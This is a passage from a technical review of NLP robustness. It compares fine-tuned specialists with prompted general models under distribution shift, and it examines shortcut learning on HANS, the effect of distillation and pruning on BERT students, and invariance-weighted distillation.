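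In *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness*, Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues (2023) prompted Mistral-7B with a few examples. Its accuracy was similar in and out of distribution, but it scored below 70% on natural language inference even in distribution. They also fine-tuned 19 models on commonly used training sets. For 14 common pairs of training and shifted test data, at least one of these specialists scored above 90% and lost no more than 3 points on the shifted data. In reading comprehension, however, no model, fine-tuned or prompted, scored above 90% and kept a similar score under shift.

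Like WILDS, BOSS is weighted towards demanding shifts, so it makes specialists look more fragile than they would be under a typical shift. Yuan and colleagues also found that in-distribution accuracy can be a poor guide to accuracy on shifted data. In natural language inference, as fine-tuned models improved on the training distribution, their accuracy on shifted data sometimes fell before it rose. On the altered toxic comments, it fell without recovering.

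### Does the pattern hold for current models?

In distribution, fine-tuned specialists mostly match prompted general models. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (2026) reports that fine-tuned encoders match and often beat prompted large models when the set of labels is fixed, at a tenth to a hundredth of the cost or less.

Three comparisons from 2026 also include shifted data. In *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two encoders, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, on social media posts that express joy, sadness, anger or fear. They tested each encoder on its own dataset and on the others, and compared it with GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model. In *Cross-Dataset Stability of Expert-Informed Skill Prompting and Fine-Tuning*, Wu and Liu (2026) trained a BERT model to spot metaphors in one Chinese dataset and tested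 it on two more. In *Small LLMs for Biomedical Claim Verification*, Kumar (2026) trained small models to judge whether evidence supports a medical claim, refutes it or leaves it open. The scores below are macro-F1, which gives rare classes the same weight as common ones.

| Specialist / general model (zero-shot) | Specialist, own data | General model, same data | Specialist, shifted data | General model, same data |
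|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotions: tabularisai / GPT-6 Luna | 71.7 | 70.6 | 55.3 | 70.6 |
| Emotions: XLM-EMO / GPT-6 Luna | 69.0 | 68.0 | 59.6 | 68.0 |
| Metaphors: BERT / Qwen3.6-27B | 91.8 | 81.9 | 80.7 | 78.8 |
| Medical claims: Mistral-7B / GPT-4o | 88.4 | 85.6 | 44.4 | 53.2 |
| Medical claims: Mistral-7B / GPT-5 | 88.4 | 77.9 | 44.4 | 42.4 |

(In the emotion study, every dataset is the home dataset of one specialist and a shifted one for the rest, so GPT-6 Luna has the same average in both columns.)

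The older pattern holds, with exceptions. The specialist scores higher on its own data in every row, though its one-point leads on emotions are too small to mean much. On shifted data, the general model scores higher in three of the five rows. The metaphor study again shows that a smaller drop doesn't guarantee a higher score, since Qwen loses 3 points and BERT loses 11, but BERT still scores higher. Kumar ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so its scores probably understate what it can do.

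Results on emotions also vary widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. On GoEmotions, by far the largest dataset, GPT-6 Luna scored 56.3 and a tabularisai model trained on GoEmotions scored 77.8. Even XLM-EMO models trained on other datasets averaged 60.6 there. On a German dataset with only 1,388 training texts, GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4 and the specialist scored 71.2. Piccolo and colleagues estimate that on a new dataset, GPT-6 Luna could be from 14 points behind to 31 points ahead of an XLM-EMO model trained elsewhere. That range is too wide to choose a model by, so a developer would have to test both on their own data.

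### Size or narrowness?

Most of these comparisons set a large general model against a small specialist, so the difference in size may explain the results as well as the specialist's narrow training. When the size is the same, fine-tuning often helps on shifted data. Wu and Liu also fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B, and its average on the two shifted datasets rose from 78.8 to 83.5, though all of the gain came from one of them. In *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content* (2025), fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to answer questions about web pages raised its accuracy on unfamiliar websites from 72.6% to 81.0%. But the fine-tuned model scored 98.2% on familiar websites, and much larger models reached up to 97% on the unfamiliar ones with a prompt alone. In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP* (2026), fine-tuning improved small models on six Italian medical datasets they had not trained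 on, but they remained behind a prompted model with 32 billion parameters.

Training on several datasets for the same task may help more. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model trained on many hate-speech datasets. On one of them, the model scored 59.8 before this training, 78.4 after training on all the others, and 81.0 when the training included that dataset too. Training on the other datasets alone therefore produced 18.6 points of the 21.2-point gain.

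Fine-tuning sometimes makes a model worse. XLM-EMO, which had already been trained on emotion data in 19 languages, averaged 61.6 as released. After Piccolo and colleagues fine-tuned it on a single dataset, it averaged 59.6 on the others. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026) examined a 70-billion-parameter model that grades other models' answers. Fine-tuning improved its grading of conciseness and readability but generally made it worse on other criteria, including factuality.

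Fine-tuning on one dataset may help under shift when the model is poor at the task and hurt when it is already good. CLIP was already good at recognising drawings, and fine-tuning it on photos made it worse at this. A small language model often has little skill at the task to lose. In Piccolo and colleagues' tests, Qwen3.5-2B, a small general model, averaged 57.1 zero-shot, barely above the 55.3 of the tabularisai models trained on the wrong dataset. So staying general is not enough to make a small model robust.

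Distillation may be a better way to use a small model. Strands Decider 2B starts from the same base model as Qwen3.5-2B, but its developers trained it to choose from any list of options, partly by distillation from a model with twice as many parameters. It averaged 66.9 on the emotion datasets. Piccolo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B did no better when given the same output format, so the improvement comes from the training. They could not separate the effect of distillation from that of the other training data, which the developers have not documented.

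The training data can matter more than a model's size or narrowness. Kumar found that every claim labelled "not enough information" in SciFact, one of the two medical datasets, comes with an empty evidence field, so a model can learn to predict the label from the empty field without using the claim. All the fine-tuned models scored 100 on that label. In the other dataset, HealthVer, inconclusive claims do come with evidence, and Mistral-7B's score on the label fell to 20.1. When Kumar trained Mistral-7B on the same number of HealthVer examples instead, it scored 65.2 on HealthVer and 69.3 on SciFact. About 23 points of the 44-point drop in the table are therefore the difference between the model's scores on the two datasets when it is trained on the one it is tested on. The other 21 come from training on SciFact instead of HealthVer.

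### Benchmark contamination

A general language model may have trained on text like the test data, just as CLIP had trained on drawings, or even on the test questions and their answers. A high score may then reflect memory. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this problem for BOSS, and write that the only way to be certain of a shift for a large language model is to test it on data published after its training data ends.

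Overlap with the training data is easier to check for a specialist, because its developer can inspect the task data. Wu and Liu removed 40 test sentences that matched sentences in their training or development data. Nobody outside OpenAI can do the same for GPT-6 Luna. The overlap can also be deliberate. Gupta and colleagues prompted Flan-T5, whose instruction training had included the training sets of all but one of the tasks, so their experiment was only partly a test of a general model.

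One way to check whether models are recalling answers is to ask the questions without the passages. *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025) did this with four OLMo models of up to 13 billion parameters. They correctly answered 2 to 6% of the questions in SQuAD and 3 to 9% of those in HotpotQA, another dataset in the 350-model study. The rates were far higher for BoolQ (36 to 61%) and SQuAD 2.0 (52 to 56%), but guessing explains much of that, because BoolQ has only yes-or-no questions and SQuAD 2.0 accepts "unanswerable" as the right answer to many of its questions. Recall therefore seems to be a small factor for these models on ordinary questions. Larger models may remember more, and the check would miss a model that benefits from having read the passages before.

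SearchQA is more suspect because a large model may already know the answers to its questions, which come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and are paired with web search results. That would help explain why text-davinci-003 beat the specialist by 26 points on SearchQA but lost by 9 on news articles. Similarly, in the 350-model study, GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT were the only prompted models with an advantage on SearchQA. Knowing trivia would not help a model answer questions about a company's internal documents.

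Contamination probably doesn't explain the whole advantage of general models. SQuAD is at least as popular as the shifted datasets, so a model that had memorised public benchmarks should do well on SQuAD too, and higher scores on both would not in themselves raise its effective robustness. GPT-6 Luna did worst relative to the specialists on GoEmotions, a public English dataset whose labels should have helped it if it had memorised them.

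## DistilBERT and MiniLM: compressed language models that rely on shortcuts

The empty evidence field that revealed a label in SciFact is a shortcut. In shortcut learning, a model relies on such a feature instead of learning the skill its developer wanted. Ordinary test data come from the same source as the training data, so the shortcut works there too and the model still scores well. Researchers can only detect the shortcut with test data on which it gives the wrong answer.

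In natural language inference, a well-studied case, the model gets two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither. The usual training set, MNLI, has about 393,000 such pairs. When every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the premise, the right answer is usually "entailment", so a model can do well on these pairs by comparing words and ignoring grammar. For example, the premise "The plumber who thanked the teacher left early" does not entail the hypothesis "The teacher thanked the plumber", but a model that relies on word overlap will answer "entailment" because the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

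### How HANS works

McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test set called HANS around three versions of this shortcut. In the broadest, lexical overlap, a premise entails any sentence made from its words. The subsequence version requires those words to form an unbroken run in the premise, so "The teacher near the plumber slept" would entail "The plumber slept". The constituent version requires them to form a complete grammatical unit in the premise, so "If the plumber slept, the teacher left" would entail "The plumber slept".

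Training on MNLI does little to correct these errors. McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 training pairs that support the lexical overlap shortcut and 261 that contradict it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can classify these pairs correctly with a second shortcut, treating the missing negation as a sign of contradiction.

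HANS has 30 sentence templates with 1,000 examples each. In half of the examples the hypothesis follows from the premise, and in the other half it doesn't. The sentences use common nouns and verbs in plausible combinations, so a model can't fail just because the words are strange. Crowd workers got 76% right and linguists 97%. The crowd workers did about equally well on both halves, so their mistakes probably didn't come from the shortcut.

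Random guessing and always answering "entailment" both score 50% on HANS, so telling them apart requires scoring the "entailment" and "non-entailment" examples separately. Models trained only on MNLI nearly always behave like the model that always answers "entailment". In *UNMASK* (2026), a BERT model with ordinary training scored 52.4% overall. It was almost always right when the answer was "entailment", but on the "non-entailment" half it got only 9.5% of the lexical overlap examples, 5.3% of the constituent examples and 1.4% of the subsequence examples right.

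The architecture does not prevent a model from learning to avoid shortcuts. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI.

### BERT and its compressed versions

In *Robustness Challenges in Model Distillation and Pruning for Natural Language Understanding* (2021; final version 2023), Du, Mukherjee and colleagues tested whether compression makes shortcut learning worse. The teacher was BERT-base, which has 109 million parameters. The students were DistilBERT and MiniLM, two 66-million-parameter models that other researchers had distilled from it. Du and colleagues fine-tuned every model the same way, for five epochs (passes through the training data), and averaged the results of three runs.

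The experiments used three tasks. The first was MNLI, with HANS as the shifted test set. In the second, FEVER, the model decides whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In the training data, a model can often predict the answer from the claim's wording alone, but this doesn't work in the two shifted test sets. In the third, QQP, the model decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing. Its shifted test sets, called PAWS, contain pairs that share nearly all their words but may differ in meaning, like "Is tea better than coffee?" and "Is coffee better than tea?"

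To compare models, Du and colleagues first calculate what fraction of its ordinary accuracy each model loses on the shifted data:

Δ = (accuracy on ordinary data − accuracy on shifted data) / accuracy on ordinary data

The relative bias of a compressed model is its Δ divided by BERT-base's. A value above 1 means the compressed model loses a larger fraction than BERT-base.

BERT-base scores 84.2% on MNLI and 59.8% on HANS, so its Δ is (84.2 − 59.8) / 84.2 = 0.290. DistilBERT scores 82.3% on MNLI and 51.2% on HANS, so its Δ is (82.3 − 51.2) / 82.3 = 0.378, about 1.30 times BERT-base's. Du and colleagues report a ratio of 1.289. The discrepancy is slightly too large for rounding to explain, but it doesn't change the conclusion.

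| | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | Relative bias, MNLI | FEVER | QQP | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 84.2 | 59.8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DistilBERT | 82.3 | 51.2 | 1.289 | 1.183 | 1.006 | 1.159 |
| MiniLM | 83.1 | 51.4 | 1.309 | 1.137 | 1.039 | 1.162 |
| First six layers of BERT-base | 80.8 | 51.6 | 1.247 | 1.163 | 1.056 | 1.155 |
| Six layers, pretrained without a teacher | 81.6 | 52.2 | 1.229 | 1.115 | 1.045 | 1.130 |

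DistilBERT scores 1.9 points below BERT-base on MNLI, a loss that a developer who tested only on MNLI might well accept for a much smaller model. On HANS it scores 8.6 points lower. Chance on HANS is 50%, and BERT-base scores only 9.8 points above that, while DistilBERT scores 1.2 points above it. The student has lost nearly all of the little that its teacher had learned beyond the shortcut.

On question pairs, DistilBERT does about as well as its teacher, scoring 48.1% on the larger PAWS set and 34.6% on the smaller one, compared with 48.9% and 34.7% for BERT-base. These are terrible scores for a yes-or-no task, so neither model is robust here. The same was true of the coloured digits, where the teacher itself relied on colour.

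### Size or distillation?

The last two rows of the table help separate the effect of size from that of distillation. Both models have 66 million parameters, like the students, but neither learned from a teacher. One is BERT-base with its upper six layers removed, and the other is a six-layer model pretrained from scratch. The model pretrained from scratch has an average relative bias of 1.130, compared with 1.159 for DistilBERT and 1.162 for MiniLM. Reducing the size therefore accounts for about four fifths of the students' extra bias. The truncated model, at 1.155, is almost as biased as the students.

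Du and colleagues read these numbers differently. They stress that the pretrained model does better than the students, and conclude that compression plays a significant role beyond the loss of capacity. But the difference is small and comes partly from how they define relative bias. All four small models are within 2.2 points of chance on HANS and can hardly fall further. If a model near chance on HANS does better on MNLI, its relative bias rises because the gap between the two scores widens. MiniLM scores 0.8 points below the pretrained model on HANS and 1.5 points above it on MNLI, and both differences raise its relative bias.

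Three runs are also weak evidence for a one-point difference. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the final classifier. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%, but accuracy on the HANS examples where relying on lexical overlap gives the wrong answer ranged from 5% to 55%. The 8.6-point gap between BERT-base and DistilBERT is harder to attribute to chance, especially since the other small models have similar scores.

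Other experiments also point to size. Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers (2021), in *Generalization in NLI*, fine-tuned BERT models of six sizes on MNLI without using a teacher for the task:

| BERT version | Parameters (millions) | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 4.4 | 64.5 | 50.0 |
| Mini | 11.3 | 72.3 | 51.0 |
| Small | 29.1 | 76.5 | 50.4 |
| Medium | 41.7 | 79.6 | 51.0 |
| Base | 110 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
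| Large | 340 | 85.9 | 72.0 |

From BERT-tiny to BERT-medium, MNLI accuracy rises by 15 points, while HANS accuracy stays at chance and only starts to improve at about the size of BERT-base. DistilBERT and MiniLM are between medium and base in size, so one would expect them to score a little above 50% on HANS even if distillation did no harm.

The exact scores depend heavily on the training setup. With their own training code, Bhargava and colleagues got 69% on HANS from BERT-base, but still only 52% from BERT-medium. The number of parameters doesn't determine the score by itself. ALBERT-base scored 66.6% with just 11 million parameters, a small number because all 12 of its layers share the same weights. DistilBERT and MiniLM have six layers, so depth may matter more than parameter count, but none of these studies tested the two separately.

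Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025), in *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, made the comparison more systematically. They trained teachers, distilled students, and models of the students' size that had no teacher, using language and image models of several sizes. They did this both with ordinary training and with eight methods designed to discourage shortcuts. On the shifted language data, the students were on average up to 5 points behind their teachers, but within about 1 point of the same-sized models without a teacher. Distillation raised accuracy on ordinary data but hardly changed it on shifted data, so the gap between the two grew.

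A bigger teacher did not reliably help. Under distribution shift, the smallest students lost 6.5 points more accuracy than their teacher when the teacher was medium-sized, and 8.1 points more when it was the larger base size.

### Why small models miss the exceptions

MNLI contains a few pairs that contradict the shortcut, and a model has to learn from them to do well on HANS. Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, showed this by removing non-entailment pairs from the training data, starting with those that had the most word overlap. After enough removals, most models fell to about 50% on HANS. Removing the same number of random pairs did not lower their scores.

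Exceptions also take longer to learn. In Tu and colleagues' experiments, BERT-base stopped improving on MNLI after about three epochs but kept improving on HANS until about the tenth. A developer who stops training when the ordinary test score levels off will stop too early. Du and colleagues trained every model for five epochs, so if small models learn exceptions more slowly, some of the students' disadvantage might disappear with longer training.

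Longer training helps some models more than others. Bandel, Goldberg and Elazar (2022), in *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training*, compared models after one epoch and after six on the lexical overlap part of HANS. BERT-base's accuracy rose from 3.6% to 43.5% on pairs where the shortcut fails, but fell from 97.3% to 62.0% on pairs where it works. Its average over the two halves rose from about 50% to 53%, because it had largely stopped using the shortcut without learning the grammar needed to replace it. BERT-large's average rose from about 59% to 75%. MNLI accuracy rose by less than a point for both models.

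Du and colleagues found more evidence in models that they pruned without a teacher. Pruning shrinks a model by deleting the weights closest to zero. Removing 20% of BERT-base's weights raised its MNLI accuracy from 84.2% to 84.4% but lowered its HANS accuracy from 59.8% to 55.5%. With 40% removed, the model was about as large as DistilBERT and scored 84.0% on MNLI and 54.7% on HANS. Both scores were higher than DistilBERT's, perhaps because the pruned model still had all 12 layers.

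They also divided the MNLI test pairs into easy and hard ones, counting a pair as easy if a model given only the hypothesis classified it correctly. Accuracy was 16.1 points higher on the easy pairs than on the hard ones with 40% of the weights removed, and 22.7 points higher with 85% removed. Pruned models thus keep more of their accuracy on pairs that can be classified from the hypothesis alone. This shortcut is different from word overlap, which suggests that the problem is not limited to HANS.

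The figure for 85% needs some caution. Du and colleagues stopped at 70% in their main experiments because training became unstable beyond that. Also, any model that gets worse overall may lose more on hard examples than on easy ones, whether or not it relies on shortcuts.

### Students that learn the task from a teacher

DistilBERT and MiniLM were distilled on general text for use in many tasks, and Du and colleagues then fine-tuned them on human labels. They are therefore not task-specific students in the strict sense, unlike the company's small classifier in the introduction, which learns its task from a large model's answers.

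Du and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT-base on each task, then trained MiniLM mostly to match its probabilities, with a weight of 0.9 on the teacher and 0.1 on the human labels. MiniLM's HANS accuracy rose from 51.4% to 53.7%, while its MNLI accuracy stayed at 83.1%. Its average relative bias fell from 1.162 to 1.103, below that of the six-layer model pretrained without a teacher. On these tasks, learning from the teacher's answers made MiniLM slightly less dependent on shortcuts.

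A change to the soft labels helped more. Du and colleagues made the teacher's probabilities more even on training examples that looked easy, to make the student less confident in the shortcut. They judged difficulty by pruning BERT-base to five degrees and measuring how much the loss on each example varied between the pruned models. Then they raised the teacher's probabilities to a power d and rescaled them to add up to one. For MNLI, d ranged from 0.5 for the easiest examples, equivalent to a temperature of 2, to 1 for the hardest, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. This brought MiniLM to 57.8% on HANS, close to BERT-base's 59.8%, and slightly raised its MNLI accuracy.

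Guo, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *RoSearch*, attacked sentiment classifiers with a program that swaps words in a sentence until the classifier makes a mistake. Task-specific students of BERT withstood the attack on only 6 to 7% of sentences, compared with 12.4% for their teacher.

### Ordinary changes of source

Few real inputs are like HANS, which was written to make a particular shortcut fail. When only the source of the text changes, the shortcut may still work. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested this kind of shift on seven datasets in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*. For example, they trained models on reviews of American restaurants and tested them on reviews of Chinese restaurants, or trained them on critics' short film reviews and tested them on long reviews by the public.

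Larger BERT models lost at least as much accuracy as smaller ones under these shifts. BERT-base lost 4.4 points going from the critics' reviews to the public's, and BERT-large lost 5.3. RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but far more pretraining data, lost 2.8. A larger model is better at learning rare exceptions, but this only helps when the new data contain many of them, as in HANS, where BERT-large did much better than BERT-base.

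Hendrycks and colleagues also concluded that distillation can reduce robustness. In their main example, which tests models on questions about news articles, DistilBERT is much worse than BERT-base, but the shift between news sources has little to do with it. After training on CNN articles, DistilBERT scored 10.2 points lower on Daily Mail articles than on CNN articles, and BERT-base scored 6.6 points lower. However, the Daily Mail questions are harder for both models, whichever source they trained on, so it is fairer to compare each model with the same kind of model trained on the Daily Mail. On Daily Mail questions, DistilBERT scored 36.7% after training on the Daily Mail and 34.8% after training on CNN, a difference of 1.9 points. For BERT-base, the difference was 1.5 points. On CNN questions, training on the Daily Mail instead of CNN lowered DistilBERT's score by 1.1 points and BERT-base's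 by 1.4.

The other results are mixed. When models trained on MNLI's transcripts of telephone calls were tested on text from letters, DistilBERT's accuracy fell by 1.9 points and BERT-base's rose by 0.9. On restaurant reviews, DistilBERT did slightly better than its teacher, averaging 91.6% accuracy to BERT-base's 90.5% over all 12 combinations of one cuisine for training and another for testing.

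DistilBERT was worse than BERT-base at recognising text from outside its task. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film review classifiers other kinds of text, such as newsgroup posts and image captions, and flagged any text on which a classifier had low confidence. At a threshold that caught 95% of the other texts, DistilBERT wrongly flagged 42.5% of the film reviews, compared with 33.0% for BERT-base. RoBERTa, the most accurate model in the study, wrongly flagged 43.0%, so size or distillation cannot be the only cause of such errors.

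Another compressed model seems at first to be as robust as its teacher. In *KroneckerBERT*, Tahaei, Charlaix and colleagues (2021) reduced BERT-base to 14.3 million parameters by replacing each large table of weights with two small ones. Multiplying the whole second table by each number in the first produces blocks that together form a table of the original size. For instance, a 768-by-768 table has 589,824 weights, while a 384-by-384 table and a 2-by-2 table have 147,460 in total. Tahaei and colleagues then trained the smaller model to match BERT-base's outputs and internal layers, both on general text and on each task.

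| Training data → shifted data | BERT-base (%) | KroneckerBERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MRPC (paraphrases) → PAWS | 61.3 | 61.4 |
| RTE (inference) → HANS | 50.7 | 52.7 |
| SST-2 (critics' film reviews) → IMDb (the public's) | 88.0 | 81.0 |

KroneckerBERT matches its teacher, BERT-base, on PAWS and beats it on HANS. But BERT-base scores at chance on HANS here because it learned inference from a different and much smaller dataset than MNLI, so the student had little room to do worse. The teacher does well under shift only on film reviews, where the student is 7 points behind, compared with 2.2 points on ordinary SST-2 test data.

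BERT-base is tiny by current standards and has little robustness on HANS for a student to inherit. Kannangara and Dutta's 2026 HANS tests use newer teachers that are more robust, so distillation could lose more of that robustness.

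## DeBERTa and Qwen students in 2026: brittleness depends on the task and the training data

Kannangara and Dutta trained each student on its task using a teacher's outputs, as the company in the introduction did with its classifier. The students were the smallest version of DeBERTa-v3, Microsoft's successor to BERT, and the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The Qwen student's teacher was the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The scores below are F1 for question answering and name recognition and accuracy for the other tasks, averaged over five training runs with ordinary distillation.

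| Training data → shifted data | DeBERTa student | Qwen student |
|---|---|---|
| Inference: MNLI → HANS | 82.0 → 52.3 | 81.9 → 51.7 |
| Inference: MNLI → SNLI (image captions) | 82.0 → 78.3 | 81.9 → 78.3 |
| Questions: SQuAD 2.0 → NewsQA | 70.6 → 39.5 | 75.5 → 16.4 |
| Questions: SQuAD 2.0 → Natural Questions (Google searches) | 70.6 → 28.2 | 75.5 → 40.9 |
| Names: CoNLL-2003 (news) → WNUT-17 (social media) | 92.2 → 47.8 | 68.3 → 27.5 |
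| Names: CoNLL-2003 → OntoNotes (mixed genres) | 92.2 → 79.0 | 68.3 → 54.9 |
| Sentiment: SST-2 (films) → Yelp (businesses) | 92.7 → 91.4 | 93.5 → 84.7 |
| Sentiment: SST-2 → CR (consumer products) | 92.7 → 87.3 | 93.5 → 74.6 |

The DeBERTa student lost 42 points on Natural Questions and 30 on HANS, but only about 1 on Yelp. Its performance on HANS was little better than guessing. The size of the drop depends on the kind of shift as well as the task, since the student that failed on HANS lost less than 4 points on SNLI.

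In-distribution scores poorly predicted which student would do better on other datasets. The Qwen student scored slightly higher than the DeBERTa student on SST-2 but 13 points lower on product reviews. Its product-review score had a standard deviation of 10.7 points across training runs, so repeating the training could produce a very different classifier. In question answering, the Qwen student was 5 points ahead on SQuAD 2.0, 13 ahead on Natural Questions and 23 behind on NewsQA.

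### Why sentiment survives and answer extraction does not

A crude rule is often enough to classify sentiment. Words such as "wonderful" and "awful" express the same opinion in a film review and a restaurant review, so a student that relies on them keeps working when the source of the text changes.

To extract an answer, a student must find the exact words in a passage, and the clues that help it find them depend on how the questions were written. People wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at the passage, so a question often repeats words from the sentence that answers it. People who type a question into Google have not seen the passage, so matching words helps less. Scoring also adds to the difference between extraction and sentiment classification, because random guessing gets about half of the sentiment labels right, while a randomly chosen stretch of text usually scores close to zero.

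Kannangara and Dutta similarly argue that models tend to take shortcuts on inference and question answering by relying on words and their positions. They also count name recognition among the stable tasks, which is hard to reconcile with a 44-point drop on WNUT-17. WNUT-17 is full of rare and new names, and its difficulty probably explains part of that drop. To separate the effect of difficulty from that of distribution shift, one would need to train a student on WNUT-17 itself, and another on Natural Questions.

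Brittleness also depends on the task in models trained without distillation. One model that Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned on SST-2 scored 1.5 points higher on Yelp than on SST-2. Every model they fine-tuned on SQuAD lost at least 25 points on NewsQA and at least 26 on Natural Questions.

### Weighting examples by the teacher's consistency

Kannangara and Dutta propose two causes. The distillation data contain shortcuts, which the student learns along with the task. In addition, the teacher itself relies on shortcuts for some examples, but ordinary distillation gives its outputs on those examples as much weight as the rest. Their remedy, invariance-weighted distillation, has four steps:

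1. GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, rewrites each training example in several ways that should not change the right answer. The rewrites of a sentence praising a film might use a negated insult or praise a product instead. The researchers discard any that change the label.

2. The teacher answers every version, and the researchers compute the average disagreement between pairs of its answers: D = 2 / (K(K − 1)) · Σ_{u<v} d(ŷ_u, ŷ_v). Here K is the number of versions, including the original, and ŷ_u is the teacher's answer to version u. The distance d depends on the task. For question answering it is 1 minus the F1 between two answers, and for inference it measures the difference between two lists of class probabilities.

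3. Each example gets the weight w = exp(−D/τ), where τ controls how sharply the weight falls as disagreement grows. Dividing by the average weight in the training batch keeps the average at 1.

4. The student trains on all the versions with the usual distillation loss, except that the weight multiplies the term for matching the teacher. The term for the human label keeps its full strength.

Suppose a batch has two questions, each in three versions. The teacher answers "1912" to every version of question A, so D is 0 and w is 1. For question B it answers "1912", "1912" and "Chicago". The three distances are 0, 1 and 1, so D is 2/3 and, with τ = 1, w is exp(−0.667) = 0.513. The average of the two weights is 0.757, and dividing by it gives 1.32 for A and 0.68 for B. Other values of τ give very different results:

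| τ | Weight of A | Weight of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.997 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 1.32 | 0.68 |
| 30 | 1.01 | 0.99 |

A consistent teacher can still be wrong. If every rewrite of an example preserves a shortcut, a teacher that relies on it will give the same wrong answer each time, and the example will get full weight.

The paper's proof has the same limit. It splits the teacher's probabilities for one version of an example into π + s, where π is the average over all versions and s is the deviation from that average. Under some independence assumptions, the weights reduce the influence of s on the student's training relative to π. But the proof treats only s as spurious, so a shortcut that appears in every version becomes part of π and is counted as genuine knowledge.

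The method therefore depends on rewrites that disrupt the right shortcuts. For MNLI, Kannangara and Dutta asked for rewrites with more or less word overlap and rewrites that break shortcuts based on sentence structure. HANS tests for exactly these shortcuts, so it was a partly foreseen shift for the students trained on the rewrites.

### Most of the gain comes from the paraphrases

One comparison separates the effect of the weights from that of the extra text. It trains a student on the same paraphrases with ordinary distillation, giving every example equal weight. These are the results for DeBERTa:

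| Test data | Ordinary distillation | With paraphrases | With paraphrases and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (in distribution) | 82.0 | 85.3 | 84.7 |
| HANS | 52.3 | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| SNLI | 78.3 | 80.2 | 80.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (in distribution) | 70.6 | 51.5 | 51.4 |
| NewsQA | 39.5 | 54.4 | 55.1 |
| Natural Questions | 28.2 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| WNUT-17 | 47.8 | 46.8 | 48.0 |
| CR | 87.3 | 85.3 | 87.6 |

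The full method raises the score on Natural Questions by 23.8 points, and the paraphrases alone account for 23.7. On HANS, they account for 8.6 of the 9.1 points gained. Over all eight shifted datasets, the weights add an average of about 0.8 points for DeBERTa and 2.5 for Qwen. The weights help most on sentiment, but Kannangara and Dutta switched to τ = 0.1 and a different distance for that task because these gave better results, so the gain may be partly due to tuning.

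Weighting has little effect when the weights are nearly equal. At τ = 1, the average weight on MNLI before rescaling was 0.87, with a standard deviation of only 0.10. In a test with 5,000 training examples, raising τ from 1 to 30, which makes the weights almost uniform, barely changed HANS accuracy (53.4% and 53.9%). On Natural Questions, however, lowering τ from 1 to 0.1, which makes the weights more uneven, raised the score from 35.9 to 45.3, probably because the teacher's answers varied more there.

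The paraphrases lower the DeBERTa student's score by 19 points on SQuAD 2.0, the task it trained on. The Qwen student loses 27 points on SQuAD 2.0, falling from 75.5 to 48.8, while its score on Natural Questions rises from 40.9 to 57.3. A service whose users mostly ask SQuAD-like questions would be worse off with the paraphrases.

Kannangara and Dutta suggest that the paraphrases moved the training data away from SQuAD. A more specific explanation may be that the students declined to answer less often. About half of the SQuAD 2.0 test questions have no answer in the passage, and a model gets these right only by declining to answer. A student that never declined could score at most about 50, which is close to what both students scored after training on paraphrases. Never declining would also raise scores on shifted datasets where most questions have answers. If this is what happened, part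 of the apparent gain in robustness comes from declining less often. The paper does not report separate scores for answerable and unanswerable questions, which would show whether this explanation is right.

Extra training may explain some of the other gains, because models can take a long time to learn exceptions to the word-overlap shortcut. Every student made the same number of passes through its data, but the paraphrased data had about five versions of each example, including the original, so the students trained on it took about five times as many steps.

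Another experiment casts doubt on how much the paraphrases help with HANS. With the teacher's weights in both cases, students scored 56.2% on HANS when trained only on the original texts and 57.3% when trained on every version. The difference was larger on SNLI, where they scored 77.4% and 80.5% respectively.

Changing the loss without adding text did not help much. Kannangara and Dutta tried three other distillation losses on DeBERTa, and the scores stayed between 51 and 53 on HANS and between 25 and 31 on Natural Questions.

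### The amount of distillation data

More examples helped the DeBERTa student much more on HANS than on ordinary test data. These figures are for the full method:

| Training examples | MNLI (%) | HANS (%) | SNLI (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 83.3 | 52.0 | 79.7 |
| 8,000 | 84.3 | 52.4 | 79.8 |
| 10,000 | 84.8 | 60.8 | 80.6 |
| 30,000 | 86.4 | 62.6 | 82.5 |
| 50,000 | 87.4 | 68.2 | 82.7 |

Going from 5,000 to 50,000 examples added 4 points on MNLI and 16 on HANS. For Qwen, HANS accuracy rose from 53.2% to 66.2%.

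A plausible explanation is that exceptions to the lexical overlap shortcut are rare. Only 261 pairs in all of MNLI contradict it, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about three, too few for most students to learn much from, while a sample of 50,000 would contain about 33.

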